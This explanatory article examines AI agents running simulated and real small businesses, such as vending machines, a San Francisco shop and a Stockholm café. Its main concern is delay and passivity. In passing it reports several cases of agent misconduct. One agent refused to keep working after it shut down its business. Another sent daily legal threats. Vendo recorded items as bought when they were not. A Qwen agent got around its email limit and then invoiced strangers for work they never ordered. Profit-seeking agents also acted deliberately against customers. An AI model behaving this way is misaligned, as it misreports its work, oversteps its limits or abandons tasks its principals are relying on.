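# AI agents running small businesses: delayed decisions, avoided choices and missed bets

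## How AI agents are put in charge of a business

A language model produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when software gives it tools, such as email, ordering and payment, and runs it in a loop where it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Since 2025, researchers and companies have put these agents in charge of small businesses. Many of the businesses are simulations, but others are real, including office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and four radio stations.

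Running a business is a long-horizon task, one that requires many successive decisions whose effects appear days or months later. Today's order determines what the agent can sell next week, and a slightly wrong price loses a little money every day until someone corrects it. Some agents have erred by no longer acting, holding on to cash, putting off hard choices for months or passing up promising bets, while others have spent money and made promises far too readily.

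Much of the evidence, including most of the financial figures, comes from one company, Andon Labs, which Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. It built the best-known simulation and operates the shop, the café and the radio stations. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders opened the shop to find out what an agent can and cannot handle, and care less about retail margins. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the firms Andon Labs has worked with. So the company has a professional reason to publish failures, but also a commercial reason to want its experiments to impress.

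### One simulated day

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave agents a simulated vending machine to run and described the loop in detail.

Each day begins with the simulation sending the agent a list of what customers bought and a notice of any new email. The agent reads the email, which may include a wholesaler's price list or a notice that goods have arrived, and checks the cash balance and the storage room. If stock is low, it writes to a wholesaler with the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge, and the goods come a few days later. In the best run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the agent noted that 46 units remained and that it was selling six or seven a day, then changed its order to 60 Red Bulls at $1.95 each, for a total of $117.

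Filling the machine is physical work, so the agent sends written instructions to a second agent that stands in for a human worker. This sub-agent loads the products, collects the cash and sets the prices. The main agent can then write notes for itself before calling a tool that ends the day. The other tools also move the clock forward, by five minutes to five hours.

Nothing obliges the agent to do any of this. It can end the day at once, every day, and the simulation will let it.

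The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and memory and controls when it runs. Backlund and Petersson kept theirs simple because an elaborate harness might favour some models over others. If the model replies without using a tool, their harness sends a fixed prompt to continue its mission, and the model runs again. The choice of harness can matter a good deal in a study of delay, because an agent that runs only when a message arrives cannot use the time between messages to look for a cheaper supplier, however good the model is.

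The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness has to resend the history each time. The model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In most runs, Vending-Bench limited this window to the last 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled the window after 51 simulated days on average, and from then on new messages pushed out old ones. A supplier's terms from the first week were lost by the third month unless the agent had copied them somewhere.

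The agent writes notes for itself in a memory file, and these survive when the harness clears older text. Vending-Bench gave the agent a plain scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it could search by meaning. Notes help later only if the agent rereads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, even recording whether the day had been good, but never retrieved any of these summaries. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that writing them may still have helped the model reason.

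The same limit seems to cause trouble outside simulations. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs guessed that it explains the Stockholm café's surplus orders. Once an earlier order has left the context window, she said, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

### Vending-Bench and Vending-Bench 2

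The original benchmark starts the agent with $500 and charges it $2 a day. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The simulation calculates customer purchases with a formula that the agent never sees. For each product, it stores a reference price, a level of base sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by one percent. It multiplies base sales by a factor that depends on the elasticity and the gap between the agent's price and the reference price. With a hypothetical elasticity of −2, a price 10 percent above the reference would cut sales by about 20 percent. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and too many options can reduce sales by up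 to half. It then adds random noise and caps sales at what the machine holds. The agent can learn how all this works only by trying different prices and products and observing the results.

The score was net worth, meaning cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, OpenAI's o3-mini $906.86 and OpenAI's GPT-4o $335.46. One person who had never seen the task played it for five hours and finished with $844.05, which gives only a rough idea of how people would do. The models are long out of date, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

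This kind of score penalizes an agent little for stopping early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest result was $476, which is the starting $500 less twelve daily fees, and its worst run by sales sold nothing. An agent that gave up in the first weeks could therefore finish with more than GPT-4o's average, which came from runs that did trade.

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released later in 2025, is tougher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The only score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent can set itself reminders, is warned in its instructions that payments are irreversible, and must act without help from a user.

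| | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting cash and daily fee | $500, $2 | $500, $2 |
| Length of a run | 2,000 messages | One simulated year, 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Context window | 30,000 tokens in most runs | 69,000 tokens |
| Suppliers | Replies modelled on real wholesalers | Some overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business |
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock | Cash only |

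Under these rules, an agent that does nothing will go bankrupt before the year ends. Its $500 covers the $2 daily payments for 250 days, and bankruptcy follows after ten missed payments. But an agent that trades a little and then stops can easily stay solvent all year, and the final balance doesn't show whether it earned steadily or stopped trading in the spring. Stock left unsold on the last day counts for nothing, so it is correct to stop buying near the end.

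In the latest standings, from the end of July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,181.87, according to a RuntimeWire article of 30 July summarised by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the same figure but attributes it to Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, in which several agents run rival machines and can trade with each other. TechFeed's more detailed account reports the two versions separately. It says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won an Arena round on 24 July with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

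The ranking had been different a few weeks earlier, when Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), which has the same name as the paper, put Claude Opus 4.7 first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable, did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that the team first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had already reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, but also that it showed none of the deceptive conduct seen in recent Claude models. Petersson attributes the lower scores to Anthropic dropping a part of its training meant to teach business skills. Nobody has isolated that cause in an experiment, but if he is right, a model's rank depends partly on whether its developer trained it for business, and a low score is weak evidence about its general ability.

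Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year. Claude Opus 5, the leading model, reached less than a fifth of that. The estimate is a calculation of what good play could achieve, so it doesn't show what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

Other groups have since built their own simulations. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a benchmark of vending operations, lists Merchant-Bench and StoreBench, which each simulate one online store; E-Commerce Bench, which simulates up to four stores that share a warehouse; and RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket. CEO-Bench gives the agent a simulated company. *AutoVend* points out that these differ from most tests of agents because a seller's decisions keep affecting stock and cash long after the agent makes them.

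### The real businesses and their results

Anthropic's Project Vend came first. In 2025 the company let Andon Labs install a vending machine in its San Francisco headquarters, managed by a Claude model called Claudius. Claudius sold unusual items for a vending machine, such as engraved tungsten cubes. Observer reports that it lost money at first and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts.

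Andon Labs then placed more machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with total sales of more than $14,000. The agents decided what to stock and when, what to charge and which supplier to use, and they took customer requests over Slack. They could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and physical work.

Futurism reports that a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and had two AI agents, one to run it and one to act as chief executive. The kiosk went bankrupt. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the newspaper's reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory.

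**Andon Market.** The San Francisco shop opened on 10 April 2026, as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) records. Its agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the goods and the prices, found painters and contractors, applied for a loan and hired two people. Those two are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so the agent's power over them has limits. (It did dismiss a worker in August, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported.)

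The lease makes delay expensive. Rent is roughly $250 a day, or $270,000 over three years, and the whole starting budget would cover only about thirteen months of it. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg. The same report puts the loss in the first weeks at about $13,000. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely, and they were right. Petersson said in his mid-2026 talk that the shop was not doing well, and in September Slashdot relayed a visitor's report that it had no customers and was "losing money fast".

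**Andon Café.** The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of a little over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona had short instructions to run the café at a profit, be friendly, work out the details alone and ask for new tools if necessary. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained the permits for food and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired the staff. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, revenue in the first fourteen days was over $4,000. Mona also struck deals in that period with a customer who paid $952 for 300 free-coffee vouchers to give away and a start-up that paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months.

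The boom was brief. In May, Republic World reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, with much of the money spent on one-time setup costs. Petersson later said the café had lost "6K" in a few months under Gemini, without naming the currency. His chart leaves out fixed costs, which may be why that loss looks so much smaller than the amount spent from the budget.

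Around midyear, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Results seemed to improve, though the cumulative line on Petersson's chart stayed below zero. He warned against reading much into the comparison, because Gemini had run the café while newspapers were writing about it and curious visitors were coming in, and conditions were calmer by the time GPT-5.5 took over.

In the latest figures, reported in November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the token costs (the charges for running the model) equalled or exceeded revenue. At that scale, the AI manager's deliberation is a major expense, so the business has a reason to want decisions made quickly.

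**The radio stations.** Andon Labs also gave four models a station each. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes identical starting conditions: the same instructions, $20, and full control over music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. The models had to find their own sponsors. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with ChatGPT's assistance, gave these totals in August, counted from a public launch on 14 May:

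| Model | Listening hours | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

These are revenues, not profits, and the way the stations spent the money is a separate matter.

Petersson is much more positive about the machine at Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His view has some merit. Claudius did start with losses, and Petersson readily admits that the café and the shop, which involve contractors, baristas and city regulators, run less smoothly. But he gave no profit figure for the machine, and no human manager ran a similar one for comparison.

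The claim also seems at odds with his own company's estimate that good human play would earn more than five times what the best agent earns in the simulation. Both could be true. An office machine's small, fixed set of customers may limit what any manager could earn, while the simulated year may leave more room for a strategy that agents have not found.

Lichtenberg's article also describes a less flattering trial. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy items for the attendees, and dozens of requests came in at once. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson thought the agent did very well with a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

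## When waiting becomes procrastination

Vendo placed its whole order the night before the Fortune conference, as a procrastinating person might. It had also lost track of several requests, and an agent can't be putting off a task it has forgotten. To call a delay procrastination, we need to know what information the agent had and what it could gain by waiting.

Large decisions matter most here. They commit a considerable share of the business's money or time, or are hard to reverse. Any cutoff for "considerable" is a convention, but a tenth of the cash on hand would be reasonable. Only money the business couldn't get back should count, so buying a $1,000 machine that a dealer would take back for $900 puts $100 at stake. Dismissing an employee can be a large decision even if it costs almost nothing, because the worker is unlikely to return. Changing the price of a can of cola is a small decision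 because the agent can change it back the next day.

An agent procrastinates over a decision when four conditions hold together:

- The agent has the decision in view.
- It has the authority and the means to decide and to act.
- On the information available at that moment, no later date for deciding is worth more than deciding now.
- It still doesn't decide.

An agent procrastinates when it keeps putting off a decision it could make, even though the harm from waiting now outweighs the value of what it could learn by waiting. Deciding against a purchase counts as a decision. The definition doesn't imply that the agent feels dread or reluctance.

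"Procrastination" is an informal word for delay by business agents, and none of the main evaluations seems to use "procrastinate" as a term. Andon Labs titled its August 2026 post about the dismissal at its San Francisco shop "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) uses "passivity". Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes "endless sleep loops" in an experiment that gave seven agents $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, and the one running on Muse slept for over 40 hours straight. These phrases describe how long an agent took or how little it did, but a long delay can still be the right choice.

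### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the theory of delay for companies deciding when to make a big investment. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed that a company that can't recover its money and can choose when to invest should not go ahead just because the expected return exceeds the cost. Investing today gives up the option of investing later with better information, and the company should count the value of that option as part of the cost. They found that, on reasonable assumptions, the company should wait until the project is worth about twice what it costs.

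Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory on this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, a project costs *I* and its value fluctuates at random. The best policy is to invest as soon as the value reaches

*V\** = *β* / (*β* − 1) × *I*

where *β* is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate, the volatility of the project's value and the income the company forgoes by waiting. Higher volatility raises the threshold and higher forgone income lowers it. With an interest rate of 4 percent, forgone income of 4 percent a year and volatility of 20 percent, *β* is 2 and the threshold is twice the cost.

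A vending agent needs only ordinary arithmetic to decide whether to wait. Suppose a second machine costs $1,000 and can't be resold, and 100 days remain. There is a 60% chance that the new site is good and the machine earns $40 a day. Otherwise it earns nothing.

If the agent buys now, its expected gain is 0.6 × $40 × 100 − $1,000 = $1,400, so under the simple rule it should buy. Suppose a decisive test will show in ten days whether the site is good. The agent can then keep its money if the site is bad, or buy with 90 days of earnings left if it is good. Waiting is worth 0.6 × ($40 × 90 − $1,000) = $1,560, $160 more than buying now. If the test takes twenty days, waiting is worth 0.6 × ($40 × 80 − $1,000) = $1,320, $80 less than buying now.

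Waiting saves the agent $1,000 in the four cases out of ten where the site is bad, or $400 on average. It costs $40 a day in the other six, or $24 a day on average. The value of waiting *d* days is therefore $400 − $24*d*, which reaches zero at about day 17.

Now suppose the agent waits ten days and the test comes back good. Buying the machine is then worth $2,600. The agent has nothing left to learn, so any further delay is procrastination and costs the full $40 a day. By day 75, the machine could earn back only its purchase price, and an agent that has waited until then is right not to buy it. Anyone who read only the last few weeks of its records would see a sensible refusal and miss the earlier procrastination.

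If the result of the twenty-day test will arrive on day 20 whatever the agent does, the agent should buy at once, and its first days of waiting are a mistake. By day 4, though, buying is worth only $1,304, while waiting for the result is still worth $1,320, so the agent should now wait. An assessor who counted all twenty days as a mistake would be wrong about sixteen of them. For a similar reason, the third condition compares deciding now with deciding at any later date. Looking only one day ahead would count day 3 of a sensible ten-day wait as a mistake, because that day costs $24 and brings no new information.

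The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. If a dealer would pay $600 for a failed machine, waiting saves only $160 on average and stops being worthwhile within seven days. If nobody will buy the machine back but the site has a 90 percent chance of being good, waiting stops being worthwhile in under three days. These calculations don't address how much of its money a business should risk on such a bet.

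In the basic economic models, new information arrives whether or not a company acts. The price of oil, for example, moves even if the company doesn't drill. But a shop agent often has to do something to learn anything. If it postpones the second machine without arranging the test, it loses an average of $24 a day and learns nothing from the delay.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates a software start-up that an agent runs for 500 days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the company pays its costs at once but may wait weeks for the returns, so an agent has some reason to look at early results before spending more. The simulation hides customers' satisfaction and willingness to pay, and the agent has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. But the company starts with no customers, so an agent that delays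 its launch to understand the market will get few of these signals. What it learns early also goes out of date, because competitors periodically raise customers' expectations.

A delay costs a business what an earlier decision would have earned or saved and, sometimes, what the agent's extra thinking costs. Rent doesn't count, because the shop owes it either way. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran a vending simulation with Andon Labs that charged agents for the tokens they used. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that the agents economised, with their reasoning logs showing that they came to weigh refund decisions less carefully. Charging agents for thinking may therefore shorten delays but make the decisions worse.

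### Five delays that look like procrastination

Finding out why nothing happened in a shop for a week takes more than the sales figures. A log might show the reason if it records the text the model received, its tool calls and messages, and any reasoning it wrote down.

An agent may have good reason to wait. For example, it might hold back an order for winter scarves until Friday, when a second wholesaler has promised a price list. If the wait is justified, the log would show what the agent expected to learn, when, and how the answer could change the order. It would also show an order or a refusal soon after the list arrived. If the list arrived and the agent still did nothing, its stated reason no longer justifies the delay. Bottleneck Labs' agents might have had good reason to sleep if they were waiting for replies to their emails, and the best evidence would be what they did when they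 woke up.

Forgetting can produce the same silence. An agent notes on Monday that the drinks fridge is failing and plans to compare replacements. By Thursday the note has dropped out of its context window, and the agent never looks it up. To attribute the silence to forgetting, a reviewer would need to see in the log that the matter came up once, then disappeared from the text the model received, and that no memory search retrieved it. If the note was still in the model's context on Thursday, forgetting is a poor explanation. Backlund and Petersson list forgotten orders among the failures of their vending agents.

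Forgetting played a part in the dismissal at Andon Market, but perhaps wasn't the only cause of the delay. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan wrote in her headline that the agent first had to be reminded of its own rules. But according to News Anyway, Andon Labs told Luna both to search its memory for existing policies and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways". Because the instruction restored the lost policy and also put the awkward question directly to Luna, we can't tell which led to the recommendation. A manager would also hardly need a written policy to notice that much lateness. A cleaner test would have reminded Luna of the policy without asking about the worker's fit.

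In other cases the agent escalates the decision to someone else. For example, it asks the owner whether to sign a $9,000 supply contract, and the owner takes eight days to reply. The log should show that the agent put a clear question to someone with the authority to answer it, then acted promptly on the answer. If the owner replied on day two but the agent didn't act until day eight, the agent is responsible for the six-day delay. If its instructions already allowed it to sign, asking may itself have been a way to put off the decision.

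An agent may also fail to notice that it has a decision to make. For example, a landlord's email about the rent might end by offering the unit next door until the 15th, and the agent might file the message as a receipt. The log would show that the model received the offer but wrote no note, plan or question about whether to take it. Luna did something similar in July. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", so it had registered the lateness but saw nothing to decide. A false belief can have the same effect. Backlund and Petersson's agents sometimes misread delivery schedules, and an agent that thinks stock is about to arrive sees no reason to order more.

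Reporters don't always separate procrastination from forgetting. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule a worker for opening day. An earlier note about the rota would support the word "forgot", but without one, Luna may never have realised that the day needed a rota. Either way, when the gap was discovered, Luna contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute, which doesn't look like reluctance.

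Finally, the agent may lack the means to carry out what it has decided. For example, it might choose a $1,200 freezer when its payment card has a $500 limit. The log would show a definite choice followed by a failed payment, or by a note that the necessary tool doesn't exist. Such gaps are common in real shops. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson joked to an audience that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning no connection through which software could operate one. According to SFist, Andon Labs' staff also had to help Luna with permits and signing the lease.

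This excuse should expire once the agent has had time to ask for help or find another route. When an agent running on Qwen 3.8 reached its email limit in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, it bought a subscription to a second mail service. (It later sent strangers invoices for work they had never ordered, so resourcefulness of this kind has its own problems.)

One delay can have several of these causes in turn. An agent might wait three days for a quote, five for the owner's approval and another nine for no reason that anyone can find. Only the last nine days would be procrastination. Procrastination is hardest to distinguish from failing to notice a decision, because the agent may write nothing in the log in either case. Someone could restart the agent from a copy saved at the time and ask it to list its open decisions, although the request might itself make the agent notice a decision it had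 missed.

### Whether a model has to intend the delay

Psychologists usually treat intention as part of procrastination. In *The Nature of Procrastination* (2007), a meta-analysis of 691 correlations, Piers Steel defines it as voluntarily delaying something one intends to do despite expecting to be worse off for the delay. A sceptic could say that a language model has no intentions and therefore cannot procrastinate.

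Expected loss is the part of Steel's definition that applies best to agents. The delay is voluntary only in the limited sense that the agent had the means to decide and did something else, such as ending the day. Intention applies only where the agent has recorded a plan. An agent that writes every day for three weeks that it will replace a supplier tomorrow fits the definition about as well as a text record can show. An agent that weighs the same choice every day without ever forming a plan doesn't fit it, but the delay costs the shop just as much. The four conditions cover both cases.

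The four conditions are also broader than Steel's definition, which requires that a person expects the delay to do harm. The conditions require only that the available information points that way, so an agent that gets the arithmetic wrong and waits in good faith counts as procrastinating. That label would be unfair to a person, but a shop owner can use it to describe what the agent did, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation. Steel found that unpleasant tasks and impulsiveness strongly predict procrastination in people, but meeting the four conditions is not evidence that either affects a model.

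Some researchers attribute intention to business agents. Soltes and Jung read the deliberations of the agents in their simulation, and Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents' misconduct "was not an accident" and that they acted deliberately to maximise profit. Such evidence is easier to find for actions than for omissions. An agent that refuses a refund usually has to write something to the customer, but one that keeps a bad supplier for another month may write nothing at all. Models' written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced their choices. A stated plan to delay would strengthen the case that an agent was procrastinating, but requiring one would exclude many costly delays.

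### Judging a delay without hindsight

Once people know that the second machine would have made money, the days spent waiting to buy it look wasted. In the worked example, waiting ten days for the test is the right policy, but the site turns out to be good in six cases out of ten, and in each of those the agent that waited finishes $400 behind one that bought at once. A reviewer who judged only by the outcome would fault the right choice in those six cases. In the other four, the same reviewer would credit an agent that had never considered the purchase with good judgement.

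The third condition avoids this by using only the information available on the day. Someone still has to supply the probability, and an assessor who knows how things turned out will be tempted to set it too high. The designer of a simulation can look up the true odds, but nobody knows them in a real shop. Petersson, quoted by News Anyway, already knew about all 17 late arrivals when he said of the late worker that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". To judge the delay fairly, he would need to say after which late arrival there was enough evidence to fire the worker.

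Assessors can often agree without settling on an exact probability. In the example, a ten-day wait is better than buying at once whenever the chance of a good site is below about 71 percent, so an assessor who says 40 percent and another who says 65 will reach the same verdict. Cases are easiest to judge when the agent has already received the answer it was waiting for, because the original probability no longer matters. After a good test result in the example, each further day of waiting costs $40 on anyone's estimate.

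## Agents that stop acting and protect their cash

An agent that puts off one decision can still run the rest of a shop well. Passivity is a broader failing, in which an agent takes fewer actions, or fewer kinds of action, for a lasting period even though useful ones are still available. It is hard to show that useful actions were available, because stopping is sometimes right, as when a vending agent stops buying stock near the end of a simulation.

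### The stalled vending machines of 2025

The early cases come from the original Vending-Bench, whose models are now obsolete. Backlund and Petersson found that failed runs usually began with the same small mistake. The agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email, but the simulation could deliver them later that day. When the agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine, it got an error because the goods weren't in storage. It treated the error as a crisis, when checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

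The models reacted in very different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent declared the business closed because it believed that ten days without sales meant failure. The actual rule was ten missed fee payments. When it noticed it was still being charged the $2 daily fee, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused every later prompt to continue. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

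Some of the agents that stopped selling were still trying to act. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent malfunctioned and began typing its tool calls as ordinary text. For about 1,300 messages it kept announcing that it was moving to the next day, but it never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its goods arrived, and concluded that the wholesaler had cheated it. It then sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, to demand goods that were in its storage.

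In its most successful run, o3-mini went through stretches where it only called the tool that ends the day. It didn't restock or write to suppliers, although it had done both before. An agent can recover from such a state. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then reread an email, realised that its products had arrived and made some sales.

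Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, with five runs at each setting. Removing the fee didn't increase sales. The agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day, and the researchers suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. If so, it was responding to the fee when it should have been responding to lost sales, which are the same for an empty machine with or without a fee.

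To measure stalling, they recorded how many days passed before an agent's sales stopped for good. They also expressed this as a share of the run, because some runs covered many more days than others. These are averages for some of the models:

| | Days until sales stopped | Share of run | Days until context window was full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 52 |
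| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% | 32 |
| Human player | 67 | 100% | n/a |

On average, every model stopped selling before the end, while the human player was still selling. But the measure doesn't distinguish an agent that gave up from one that wrote threatening letters or forgot how to call its tools. It also doesn't detect agents that are only partly passive, because a machine that sells one can a week still counts as running.

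Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents broke down because their context windows filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input alone can't explain the breakdowns.

That conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. The correlation is low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight, it is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that its row comes from a single run. The higher correlation wouldn't prove much either, because a model that does little each day takes more simulated days to reach any point in its run, whether that is filling its window or breaking down.

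Haiku's sales stopped an average of 24 days before its context window was full, so lost messages are an unlikely cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window had filled and its input had stopped growing. This counts against the idea that agents fail because their input keeps getting longer, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because a full window keeps dropping old messages and 51 days is enough time to lose something important.

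### A software company with a million dollars

A vending agent can recover from most mistakes by placing another order, but inactivity is much more expensive in *CEO-Bench*, a 500-day start-up simulation that Princeton University researchers released in June 2026. The agent runs NovaMind, a software subscription company that starts with $1 million and no customers. The company goes bankrupt if its balance ever drops below zero, and the score is the cash left at the end.

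The agent works by writing Python programs that call 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables. It sets prices and usage limits, buys advertising, pays for product development and support, rents computing capacity and negotiates with large clients. Potential customers fall into 26 groups, and the individuals within each group have their own budgets and standards.

Customers decide by a fixed rule that the agent can't see. Each customer requires a minimum quality, which rises with the price. When a bill is due, the customer picks the plan whose perceived quality exceeds this minimum by the most, and cancels if no plan reaches it. Because competitors keep pushing the minimum up, a company that stops improving its product will eventually lose customers, even if its service never fails.

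Spending on development raises quality, with diminishing returns. The daily gain from spending *x* dollars is

*β* log(1 + *x*/*χ*)

where *β* and *χ* are constants. The first dollars buy the most improvement, so an agent that cuts a modest development budget to zero saves little money and gives up its most productive spending. Larger research projects take an uncertain time to finish and yield an uncertain gain. Subscription income arrives only on billing dates.

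An agent can be making good decisions while its cash falls for weeks, so its bank balance alone can be misleading. In Claude Fable 5's best run, its cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first thirty days, then grew to more than $12 million.

The harness clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that it can edit. The researchers chose this after finding that open-source harnesses didn't manage the context reliably over 500 days. They ran each of 16 models three times. These are the best results for some of them, with the number of runs that went bankrupt:

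| | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-rule program | $15,756,408 | n/a |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 |
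| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only three models finished above their starting balance, and none beat the fixed-rule program, which doesn't use a language model. The researchers estimate that the most anyone could earn is around $2.2 billion, but this is a loose accounting estimate that assumes the company can win and keep every customer group. It is therefore better to compare the models with the program and with each other.

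These figures replaced a very different set. In June, The Decoder reported best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's result later fell by more than 90%, and GPT-5.5 went from third place to a near-total loss. The fixed-rule program scored $15.76 million both times, so the rules it depends on presumably didn't change. The cause of the drop is unclear, but its size is a reason not to read much into the exact balance of any one run.

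### The evidence for passivity

The best evidence comes from the memory files. A model starts each week with only its instructions and its own notes in context, so a plan in those notes can affect what it does next. An explanation written after the agent acts doesn't play that role.

The memos from Opus 4.7's best run show that, from early on, the agent repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Opus 4.8 tried many approaches at first but became more passive after building up a cash reserve. Fable 5 was still changing its strategy late in the run.

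*CEO-Bench* also counts how often each agent used each tool per week. Opus 4.7 concentrated its activity on fewer tools than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. This fits Opus 4.7's memos, but Opus 4.8's tool use was fairly even over the whole run even though its memos became passive. An average over 500 days mixes the busy early months with the quiet later ones, so monthly counts would be better evidence of a fall in activity.

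The way the researchers chose the runs may also make the models look more cautious than they are. They analysed each model's best run, the one with the most cash among those that avoided bankruptcy. If a model is sometimes bold and sometimes cautious, and its bold runs fail, this method picks a cautious run to represent it. Opus 4.7 went bankrupt once, around day 243 judging by its average survival time, which suggests that it does not always protect its cash.

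All the runs also used the same random seed, a number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so three runs show how a model's behaviour varies in only one market. The results don't show whether Opus 4.7 would be equally cautious in a market where its first attempts at advertising happened to work.

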